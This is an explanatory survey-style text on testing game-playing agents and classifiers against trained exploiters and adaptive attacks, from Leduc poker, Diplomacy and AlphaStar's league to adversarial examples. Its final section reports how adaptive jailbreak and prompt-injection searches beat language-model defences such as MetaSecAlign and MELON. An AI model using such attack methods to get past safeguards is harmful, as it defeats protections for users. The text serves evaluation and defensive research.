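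In Leduc, a toy version of poker, a trained exploiter can be compared with an exact best response. The evaluated agent had learned to play through A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It lost an average of 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium player, which opponents can barely exploit. It lost 2.23 chips a game to the trained exploiter and 2.39 to the exact best response. These are half the reported figures of 4.46 and 4.78, which add the exploiter's average winnings in each of the two seats and so cover two games. The trained exploiter therefore achieved 93% of the possible gain and won about three times as much as the near-equilibrium player.

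Hardly any opponent can profit from a near-equilibrium player, which makes it attractive for a fixed suite. But it plays the same way against everyone and doesn't target a particular agent's mistakes. Here it won less than a third of what the agent could lose.

### Exploiters in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres and move at the same time. These researchers used the no-press version, in which players can't talk to each other. To test an agent, researchers often put one exploiter against six frozen copies of it. An exploiter no better than the agent would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

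With seven players, a game no longer has a single value to measure exploitability from, so researchers ask how much one player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else carries on as before:

exploitability of p = average over seats of (best response's score against copies of p − p's own score in that seat)

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, tested an agent called SearchBot, which starts from a "blueprint" policy learned from human games and improves on it by searching one turn ahead. They also built BRBot, a simple adversary that picks whichever move would earn the most if everyone else followed the blueprint. BRBot averaged 69.3% against six blueprints but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, less than an equal share. As a stored adversary, BRBot would have exposed the blueprint's weakness but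 revealed no weakness in SearchBot. It also scored 67.3% against DipNet, an older agent that had learned from human games too, so a stored exploiter can still work against other agents with similar training.

SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, which made it too slow to train a new exploiter against. Gray and colleagues taught a fast network to copy SearchBot's moves and trained an exploiter against the copy. That exploiter averaged at least 42%, compared with 54% for one trained against the blueprint. By the definition above, the copy's exploitability is at least 28 percentage points and the blueprint's at least 40. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot itself is almost certainly harder to exploit than its copy, which is a weaker player. That seems likely, but the exploiter never played SearchBot during training. They also invited two leading human players, who together played 35 games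 against six instances of each agent and averaged 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

Bakhtin and colleagues made training fast enough to exploit a searching agent directly. Their agent, DORA, played a two-player version of the game with only France and Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked, but DORA still scored 87% in the 26 games that counted. Exploiters did far better than the humans:

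| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| Treats DORA as a black box | 77.0% |
| Starts from DORA's networks and learns only to judge positions | 65.7% |
| Starts from DORA's networks and also learns which moves to consider | 90.5% |

An agent that beats the best humans can still lose to an exploiter, and superhuman Go programs have also turned out to have exploitable weaknesses. Longer search helped DORA only a little, lowering the best exploiter's win rate to 85.8% when DORA looked for extra moves during play.

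The exploiters that started from DORA's networks also used its policy on every turn, but they couldn't see its exact move in advance. DORA's search can produce a different policy each time it runs, so the exploiter averaged the policies from three runs and DORA chose its move from a fourth. The extra access probably helped, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the black-box exploiter also used a different learning algorithm. Access alone wasn't enough, since the exploiter that learned only to judge positions did worse than the black-box one.

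*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison, because its exploiters all search in the same way. Each takes a few samples of what the six copies of the agent might do next, tries candidate moves against those samples and picks the best. One version got its candidate moves from a network that imitates humans, and evaluated positions with a network from a separate training run. A stronger version also got candidate moves from the agent's own network, and used the agent's own evaluations of positions. With four samples, the first version scored 13, 26 and 14 percentage points above an equal share against three different agents. The second scored 34, 36 and 41 points above an equal share.

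### If every agent can be beaten

In principle, a perfect opponent could beat almost every chess program, so exploitability alone can't rank them. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

If one program starts losing after its exploiter has trained for a thousand games, and another starts losing only after a hundred million, the second is safer against most of the attackers it is likely to meet. A tester can also give every exploiter the same amount of training and compare how much they win.

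Dewey and colleagues saved copies of Solly at different stages of its training in three-player Liar's Poker, then trained exploiters against each copy for an equal budget of one million steps. Each exploiter learned to play in one of the three seats, with two frozen copies of Solly in the others. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. The exploiters earned about 1 unit a round against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 against the most advanced copies, with no material difference between the seats. So Solly became harder to exploit as it trained, at least for this kind of exploiter.

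How hard an agent is to exploit also depends on the exploiter. One of Anthony and colleagues' weaker exploiters scored 1 percentage point above an equal share with one sample of the agent's likely moves, 6 points above with two samples and 13 with four. Training made their agents harder for the weaker exploiters to beat but hardly changed the results of the strongest ones. Anthony and colleagues also warn that a poor Diplomacy agent could do well against weaker exploiters. For example, all six copies of the agent might play prearranged moves and unite against any player that deviates.

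Matches against people can amount to attacks by opponents with very little practice against the agent. In two-player Liar's Poker with three-digit hands, five elite human players each played 20 hands against Dewey and colleagues' agent. Together they won $4 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $10, which is consistent with no edge. Twenty hands give a player little chance to learn an opponent's habits, whereas the exploiter that won $12 per 100 hands had a million steps of practice. A developer who expects attackers to get that much practice, or who plans to publish the agent's weights, should test the agent against exploiters with the same practice or access.

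## The case for a suite that grows: AlphaStar's league

A tester who has trained an exploiter against one agent can add it to the suite, so that every later agent has to face it too. People who favour a growing suite want testers to keep training new exploiters, freezing them and storing them. The stored exploiters catch agents that repeat an old mistake, and adding new ones stops developers from tuning their agents to a fixed list.

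Adding an adversary to the suite can lower an agent's suite minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. So as the suite grows, the suite minimum can get closer to the true minimum but never further from it.

Most of the evidence for a growing suite comes from training rather than testing. Researchers have made Go programs and other agents stronger by training them against growing sets of opponents. The best-known example is the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

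### Double oracle and PSRO

McMahan and colleagues published the double oracle method, which AlphaStar's league resembles, in 2003. It solves a two-player zero-sum game by growing a small set of strategies for each player. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives the steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players can use only their stored strategies. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies (or random mixes of them) from which neither player can gain by switching.
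2. For each player, find a best response to the other's mix, choosing from every strategy in the full game.
3. Store the best responses and repeat until neither player finds a new one.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The only possible outcome of this small game is rock against rock, and the best response to rock is paper. Once both players have rock and paper, neither has any reason to play rock, so the equilibrium is paper against paper and the best response is scissors. Once they have all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move earns more than 0 against that mix, so the method stops. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that the solution of the final small game is also optimal in the full game.

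In rock-paper-scissors, players who respond only to the latest move will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. To avoid this, they need to keep the old moves among those they respond to. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the same cycle in self-play, where an agent that trains against itself can forget how to beat its earlier versions.

Double oracle finds a strategy that is safe to play, but the strategies it stores may make a poor test for other agents. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "pass", that draws with everything. If both players start with only pass, neither can gain by switching, so double oracle can stop at once with a suite that contains only pass. That suite gives every agent a score of 0, even one that always plays paper and so loses every game against scissors. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach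 to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related concern about training: teaching an agent to respond to an equilibrium doesn't prepare it for situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

Lanctot and colleagues adapted double oracle to games too large for exact calculation. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), stores neural-network policies and uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to a mix of them. It then plays the new policy against the stored ones, records the average payoffs in a table and uses the table to choose the next mix. The rule for choosing the mix can vary. Putting all the weight on the newest policy leads to the endless cycle from rock to paper to scissors. Equal weights on all earlier policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every stored policy a minimum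 probability, so that new policies wouldn't overfit to a few opponents.

PSRO loses double oracle's guarantee because its best responses are only approximate. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), these responses take a lot of data to train and may not be good in complex tasks. The payoff table also grows quickly. With ten policies for each player in seven-player Diplomacy, it would have ten million entries.

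### Who plays whom in AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, seeing only what is near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units and buildings. There are about 10^26 possible actions at each step, so an agent that explores at random would almost never find a working strategy. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore first trained a network for each race to imitate the human players in 971,000 recorded games. These "supervised" agents already played better than 84% of ranked humans, and every agent in the league started from one of them.

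The league trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. It periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new "player" for others to face.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | When the agent restarts from the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
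| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus older copies of them when it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four when a copy joins |

The league trained at about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players.

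The league exists to produce the main agents, and the exploiters help by finding weaknesses. A main exploiter looks for flaws in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can handle. Restarting the exploiters encourages them to find a different weakness each time. Once a copy of an exploiter joins the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it.

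### Prioritised opponent sampling

With hundreds of stored players, choosing opponents at random would waste many games on players that an agent nearly always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours difficult opponents. If an agent beats a stored player with probability x, that player gets the weight

weight = (1 − x)^p

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all the candidates. A larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own level. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of three opponents.

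| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)^2, p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The difference is largest when a single exploiter joins a big league. Suppose an agent beats each of 99 players 90% of the time and always loses to one exploiter. If every opponent were equally likely, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games and could ignore it while barely lowering its average. With p = 2, each of the 99 players has a weight of 0.01 and the exploiter a weight of 1, so the agent meets the exploiter in about half of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to improving the worst result instead of the average. The league also keeps updating its estimates of x, so an opponent the agent has forgotten how to beat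 soon regains its weight.

The method is still in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it over choosing every opponent with equal probability. The reason is the same: agents otherwise waste time on opponents too weak or too strong to learn from.

### Why exploiters can be weak players

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it might rely on a surprise attack that any other opponent would anticipate. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing their flaws, without trying to beat everyone else.

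The league's results show how specialised the exploiters were. In games between Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents, partly because exploiters outnumbered main agents. If main agents made up a third of the players, as the league's schedule implies, about one cycle in 27 would contain only main agents by chance, but only about one in 15,000 did.

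A growing suite should therefore keep an adversary if at least one agent does worse against it than against anything else in the suite, even if most agents beat it easily.

### How DeepMind tested the agents

Playing well inside the league shows only that an agent can handle opponents like those it trained with. Vinyals and colleagues also kept a fixed suite of 17 validation strategies, such as early flying units and the "cannon rush", in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base in the first few minutes. They trained these opponents without exploiters and kept them out of the main agents' training. The main agents beat a steadily growing share of the 17, where beating a strategy meant winning more than half of 160 games against it.

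For a second set of tests, DeepMind trained smaller versions of AlphaStar on one map, with Protoss players only. It rated the resulting agents on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a single number. The opponents were the validation agents and 40 early players from the full league, including league exploiters.

Against these opponents, an agent trained by self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that split its games equally between self-play and prioritised sampling. Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for self-play and 71% for the mixed scheme, so the self-play agent typically lost to some earlier version of itself more often than it won. The Elo ratings barely reflect this difference. An agent trained by prioritised sampling alone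 avoided forgetting nearly as well as the mixed one (70%), but reached only 1,273 Elo.

Adding exploiters helped considerably:

| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On this Elo scale, a 284-point lead means winning roughly 70% of games. But the test opponents included exploiters from the full league, so main agents that had trained with exploiters were probably better prepared for them.

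Relative population performance compares two leagues by playing every player in one against every player in the other. The measure is the first league's expected win rate when each league uses the mix of its own players that does best against the other's strongest reply. Suppose a league has one player, which wins 80% of its games against one opposing player and 30% against another. Its average win rate is 55%, but its relative population performance is 30%, because the opposing league's best mix is the second player alone. Vinyals and colleagues use this to measure exploitability. It is a better guide to the worst case than an average, but it covers only opponents already in the opposing league.

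The main agents played anonymously against people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online ladder. After 30 games for each race, the final versions were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Their opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder did not directly measure how exploitable the agents were under repeated play. They stopped testing an earlier version after 50 games because it was no longer anonymous.

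### Why the exploiters won less often

The league came closer than any of these tests to training a new adversary against each agent, because it repeatedly reset its main exploiters and trained them against the latest main agents. The exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents did better against the validation strategies. Vinyals and colleagues took both results as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters would also have done worse if the main agents still had serious weaknesses that the exploiters were too weak to find.

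Each new exploiter did face a harder job than the last. A main exploiter restarted from the supervised agent and trained for at most 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours. By the end, the main agents had trained for about 190 billion steps, nearly 50 times as many. The league also penalised its agents for straying too far from human play, which made it harder to find weaknesses that no human would try to exploit.

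Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *TStarBot-X* that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger despite restarting about every two days on average, which suggests that an exploiter could become strong quickly with DeepMind's computing power. But they also read AlphaStar's results as showing that its main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents as training continued.

Human players found weaknesses in AlphaStar that league training had not removed. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) watched the ladder games that DeepMind released and report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute these losses to poor scouting, meaning that AlphaStar rarely checked what its opponent was building.

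The cannon rush was also among the 17 validation strategies. Either AlphaStar still lost to the stored version, which wouldn't be visible in the overall share of strategies beaten, or beating the stored version didn't prepare it for a cannon rush by a human player. The main agents probably became more robust, since they improved against opponents they hadn't trained with. But the exploiters' declining success is poor evidence that few weaknesses remained.

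### Building better exploiters

If the exploiters were too weak, better ones should find more weaknesses and produce stronger main agents. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters lost their effectiveness in the same way. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy. Some start from a copy of the latest main agent and perfect a strategy that already works well for that agent. Others start from the supervised agent and learn strategies that the main agent rarely carries out properly. These exploiters earn a reward for each correct building or unit until they make a mistake.

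This helped exploiters reach strategies they would otherwise have missed. On six complicated build orders, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's rewards never completed the whole sequence correctly. ROA-Star's exploiters got the final item right 50% to 80% of the time after completing all the others. This supports the view that AlphaStar's exploiters missed strategies because their search was too weak.

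Huang and colleagues then trained both leagues for ten days on the same hardware and tested each main agent against every player from both.

| Measure | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

One player in the combined leagues beat the rebuilt AlphaStar 99% of the time, although the averages suggest that AlphaStar was decent and ROA-Star was better. DeepMind's original might have done better than the rebuilt version, since it trained for about twenty times as many steps. ROA-Star's improvement didn't come only from the exploiters, because it had also learned to scout and to predict its opponent's strategy. In a separate test, that addition alone raised the win rate against one strategy from 22% to 52%.

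Han and colleagues ran into weak exploiters sooner because they had much less computing power. In their copy of AlphaStar's league, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days, and restarted exploiters could hardly catch up with it. Their system, TStarBot-X, lets exploiters build on earlier ones. One kind continues from a past exploiter that now wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, or returns to its starting point if no such exploiter exists. Other exploiters start from networks that imitate a particular human strategy.

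These exploiters stayed competitive for all 57 days of training. On the last day, the main agent beat every stored player more than half the time, except a few of the newest exploiters. So an exploiter's success doesn't have to fade as the main agent improves, though TStarBot-X's main agent may have been easier to exploit than AlphaStar's.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give exploiters more frequent feedback. An ordinary exploiter may learn only at the end of a game whether it has won. Theirs also uses the frozen agent's own estimate of its prospects after each move:

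exploiter's reward = reward from the game − α × frozen agent's estimate of its future reward

The constant α is small because the agent's estimates may be wrong. In 100 hours of training on For Honor, a sword-fighting game, 16 of these exploiters reached an 85% win rate against the main agent of the time, compared with 13 ordinary exploiters. The best main agent trained with these exploiters beat the best one trained with ordinary exploiters in 80% of 1,000 duels.

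The method requires access to the agent's internal estimates, which an outside tester may not have. It could also steer an exploiter away from some blind spots. If an agent wrongly estimates that it is winning in some position, the extra reward discourages the exploiter from aiming for that position.

### Testing league-trained agents from outside

Huang and colleagues also had three professional players each play ROA-Star 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and let them study replays during the breaks. The anonymous ladder had ruled out this kind of test. ROA-Star won most of the early games, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. It won 32 of the 60 games and didn't lose more than half its games to any of the three. None of them found a way to beat it reliably in 20 games.

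A longer search can have a very different result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting-game experiment in which researchers froze a league-trained agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter won about 94% of the time. The researchers still concluded that league training helps, because the agent was harder to exploit than the league's starting agent. Humans could also beat the tested agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment.

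Growing sets of opponents have helped in other settings too. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), groups of six agents learned to stop free-riders from taking too much of a shared resource. Groups that trained against a growing pool of exploiters had exploitability scores of 1.20 to 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for groups that trained against one fixed adversary. Lower scores are better, and an unprotected group scores 6. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models became more robust when they trained against attackers that kept learning than when they trained against frozen ones.

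A league's players may still have a lot in common, since they usually share a training method and a starting point. For this reason, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a quarter of its agent's opponents from 20 separately trained drivers and the rest from the agent's past versions.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) shows that an agent's ranking can depend heavily on its opponents. It compares several ways of training agents for a card game, one of which includes more games against fixed opponents. The agents trained that way came first against all four outside opponents (a random player, a bot with hand-written rules and two language models) but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the project's own 20 agents. Nobody had trained the outside opponents to exploit the project's agents, so the results don't show which agents had the worst weaknesses.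 But a suite grown only from the project's own players would have ranked the agents that did best against outsiders among the worst, which is a good reason to add exploiters that other teams have built by other methods.

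## Do good scores against known attacks carry over to new ones?

A stored suite, even one that keeps growing, contains only adversaries that somebody has already found. Its scores are most useful if they also predict how an agent will do against new ones. They often don't, because developers can overfit, raising an agent's scores against known adversaries without making it much harder to beat. They may train on those adversaries, pick whichever of many candidate agents scores best, or build a defence that blocks a known attack but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

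### Training on the known opponent

In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023, robot arms played each other, and the organisers gave every team the same baseline agent to practise against. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained two agents in simulation with the same algorithm and settings. One agent played only the baseline, while the other learned by self-play against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents that included saved copies of Orsula's own agents.

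Over 20 matches, the agent trained only against the baseline beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, while the self-play agent beat it by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7. Testing them only against the baseline would have favored the agent that lost this matchup.

The rival lost badly to the self-play agent, even though that agent had never trained against it and nobody had searched for the rival's weaknesses. This counts against Orsula's hope that the learning algorithm, which trains an agent partly in a learned simulation of the game, would prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents even if it trained against only one. Go programs trained against known attacks have also lost to new ones.

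### Choosing the best of many candidates

A developer can overfit to a suite without training on it. Suppose a developer builds 100 equally good versions of an agent and tests each on the same suite. Their scores will still differ by chance. If this noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points above the true level on average, and a developer who picks that version will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Noise of 2 points is realistic, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% has about that much when tested on 600 images.

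The 5 points come from the expected maximum of 100 draws from a normal distribution, which is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The error grows slowly as the developer tries more candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |
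| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 points |

Real candidates aren't equally good, which makes selection less misleading. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of τ, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, both are normally distributed, and m is the expected maximum from the table. Then for the candidate with the best score:

overstatement = m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

real advantage over the average candidate = m × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

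Suppose 100 candidates have true scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 2.2 points too high, but its true score will still be about 9 points above the candidates' average. Selection inflates the winner's score most when the candidates' true scores are close together, as they often are for small variations on one design.

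A developer who picks the best of 100 candidates is selecting partly for luck, even if all of them faced the same seeds. Retesting the winner on new seeds removes this error, but it won't show whether the winner can handle adversaries outside the suite, because the retest uses the same adversaries.

### Disabling the attack

The best-documented examples of disabling an attack come from image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture x′ that someone has made by changing an original picture x slightly, by at most a small distance ε, so that a classifier gives it a label other than the correct label y. A common value for ε is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

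Attackers usually search for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, or PGD. They need a loss L, a number that is higher the more wrong the classifier is. They also need its gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would raise or lower the loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
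3. Move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps hundreds of times.

In symbols, each round computes

next picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient of L))

where "clip" carries out step 4.

PGD fails if the gradient is missing or misleading, even when adversarial examples exist close to the original picture. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. A defence can cause it by rounding its inputs, which leaves no slope to follow, or by changing each picture at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Very long chains of computation can also make gradients vanish or explode.

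Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers built their own attack for encoded pictures and trained a classifier on the adversarial examples it produced. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under that attack.

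Athalye and colleagues ran the encoded classifier as normal but computed its gradients as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Its accuracy fell to 30% because it had learned to resist only the designers' weak attack. A classifier trained on adversarial examples without any encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made for a different classifier reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended classifier reduced it only to 80%. Full access should make an attack at least as strong, so the full-access attack was probably failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

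Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack, which accounted for only a few fixed resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random patterns and cut accuracy to 0%.

These were two of nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resisting attackers with full access, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

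The other two held up. Both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one runs PGD against the current version of the classifier throughout training, so the classifier never faces a fixed set of attacked pictures. In effect, it minimises

average over training pictures of (the highest loss that any allowed change can cause)

Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of a classifier trained against an attack below what its designers had claimed. So this kind of training can protect a classifier from new attacks, if the training attack is strong and the search for adversarial inputs continues as the classifier changes. But a classifier trained with one measure of distance may do much worse against changes that are small by another measure.

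Because of these failures, Athalye and colleagues want every defence to face an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the finished defence. Only the threat model, the stated conditions on what an attacker can know and change, should limit the attacker. If the developer modifies the defence, only attacks built with knowledge of the new version count as adaptive. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

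### When adaptive attacks go stale

Developers followed much of this advice. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still weakened all thirteen defences they studied.

One of these, k-winners-take-all, is designed to break the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer produces (3.0, 2.9, 1.0). The next layer receives (3.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture turns these outputs into (3.0, 3.1, 1.0), the next layer receives (0, 3.1, 0) instead. The loss therefore jumps as the picture changes, and the gradient at any point describes the loss only in a tiny area around that point.

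The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a normally trained classifier and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack available without gradients. Such examples often fail to transfer because two networks with the same design can learn very different internal representations.

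Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture. This smooths out the jumps and shows which way the loss rises over a wider area. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the normal classifier and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network scores over 40% when it is adversarially trained without this defence.

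The table gives their results for several defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with a limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A new loss function for training | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Several classifiers combined with an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
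| ME-Net (hides random pixels, then reconstructs the picture) | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| A standard classifier checked by detectors for each class | 30% | 11% |
| The same detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Some of these defences collapsed, while others lost only part of their accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the detectors to survive, since their developers seemed to have done everything right. But the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when fooling one would have been enough. The redesigned attack targeted one at a time. Running it for longer and from more starting points lowered accuracy by only about 1 more percentage point, so the remaining 37% may be close to the true figure. That is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

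Many of the developers' adaptive attacks didn't account for an important part of the defence they were testing. ME-Net's developers, for example, used an existing technique for attacking defences that lack usable gradients. They didn't allow for ME-Net's random choice of pixels, although researchers had already published a method for attacking randomised defences. Averaging over 40 random choices produced most of the drop in the table.

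The Odds are Odd did test its detector with the method for randomised defences. The detector adds noise to a picture and flags it if the classifier's scores change suspiciously, and it reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. The attack averaged over the noise, but it aimed to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, and unusual confidence is one of the things the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each attacked picture's scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once they also averaged over the noise.

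An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence. When developers reuse it on a new defence, it becomes a known attack, and they can easily build a defence that it fails against, even by accident. Knowing the old attacks may make this more likely, since developers tend to keep changing a defence until those attacks stop working. A report that a defence passed an adaptive test should therefore explain how the testers changed the attack for that defence.

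Image-classifier testing now relies heavily on AutoAttack's four fixed attacks, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the de facto standard. Privacy researchers have repeated the earlier mistake with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that developers changed the gradients the attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Some defences had appeared to avoid a trade-off between privacy and robustness, but much of this apparent advantage disappeared under adapted attacks.

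### Defences for language models

Language models face two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do something its developers forbid. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. Developers often test defences against stored attack texts, which makes it easy to overfit the defences to those texts.

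Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four types: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and checks based on hidden information. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the search method they thought most likely to work, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences based on extra instructions, a benchmark's stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

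A new search for attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. So the stored attacks were misleading mainly because they were old, and tailoring new attacks to the defence made them stronger. In a smaller comparison, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

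These rates measure what a determined attacker with a large budget can do, which may be much worse than what a typical attacker does. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still help stop unsophisticated attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The fixed test used five families of stored attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive test ran six automated searches on 40 cases, and each search could revise its attack after seeing how the defended model responded. The table shows the attacks' average success rate, so lower is better.

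| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
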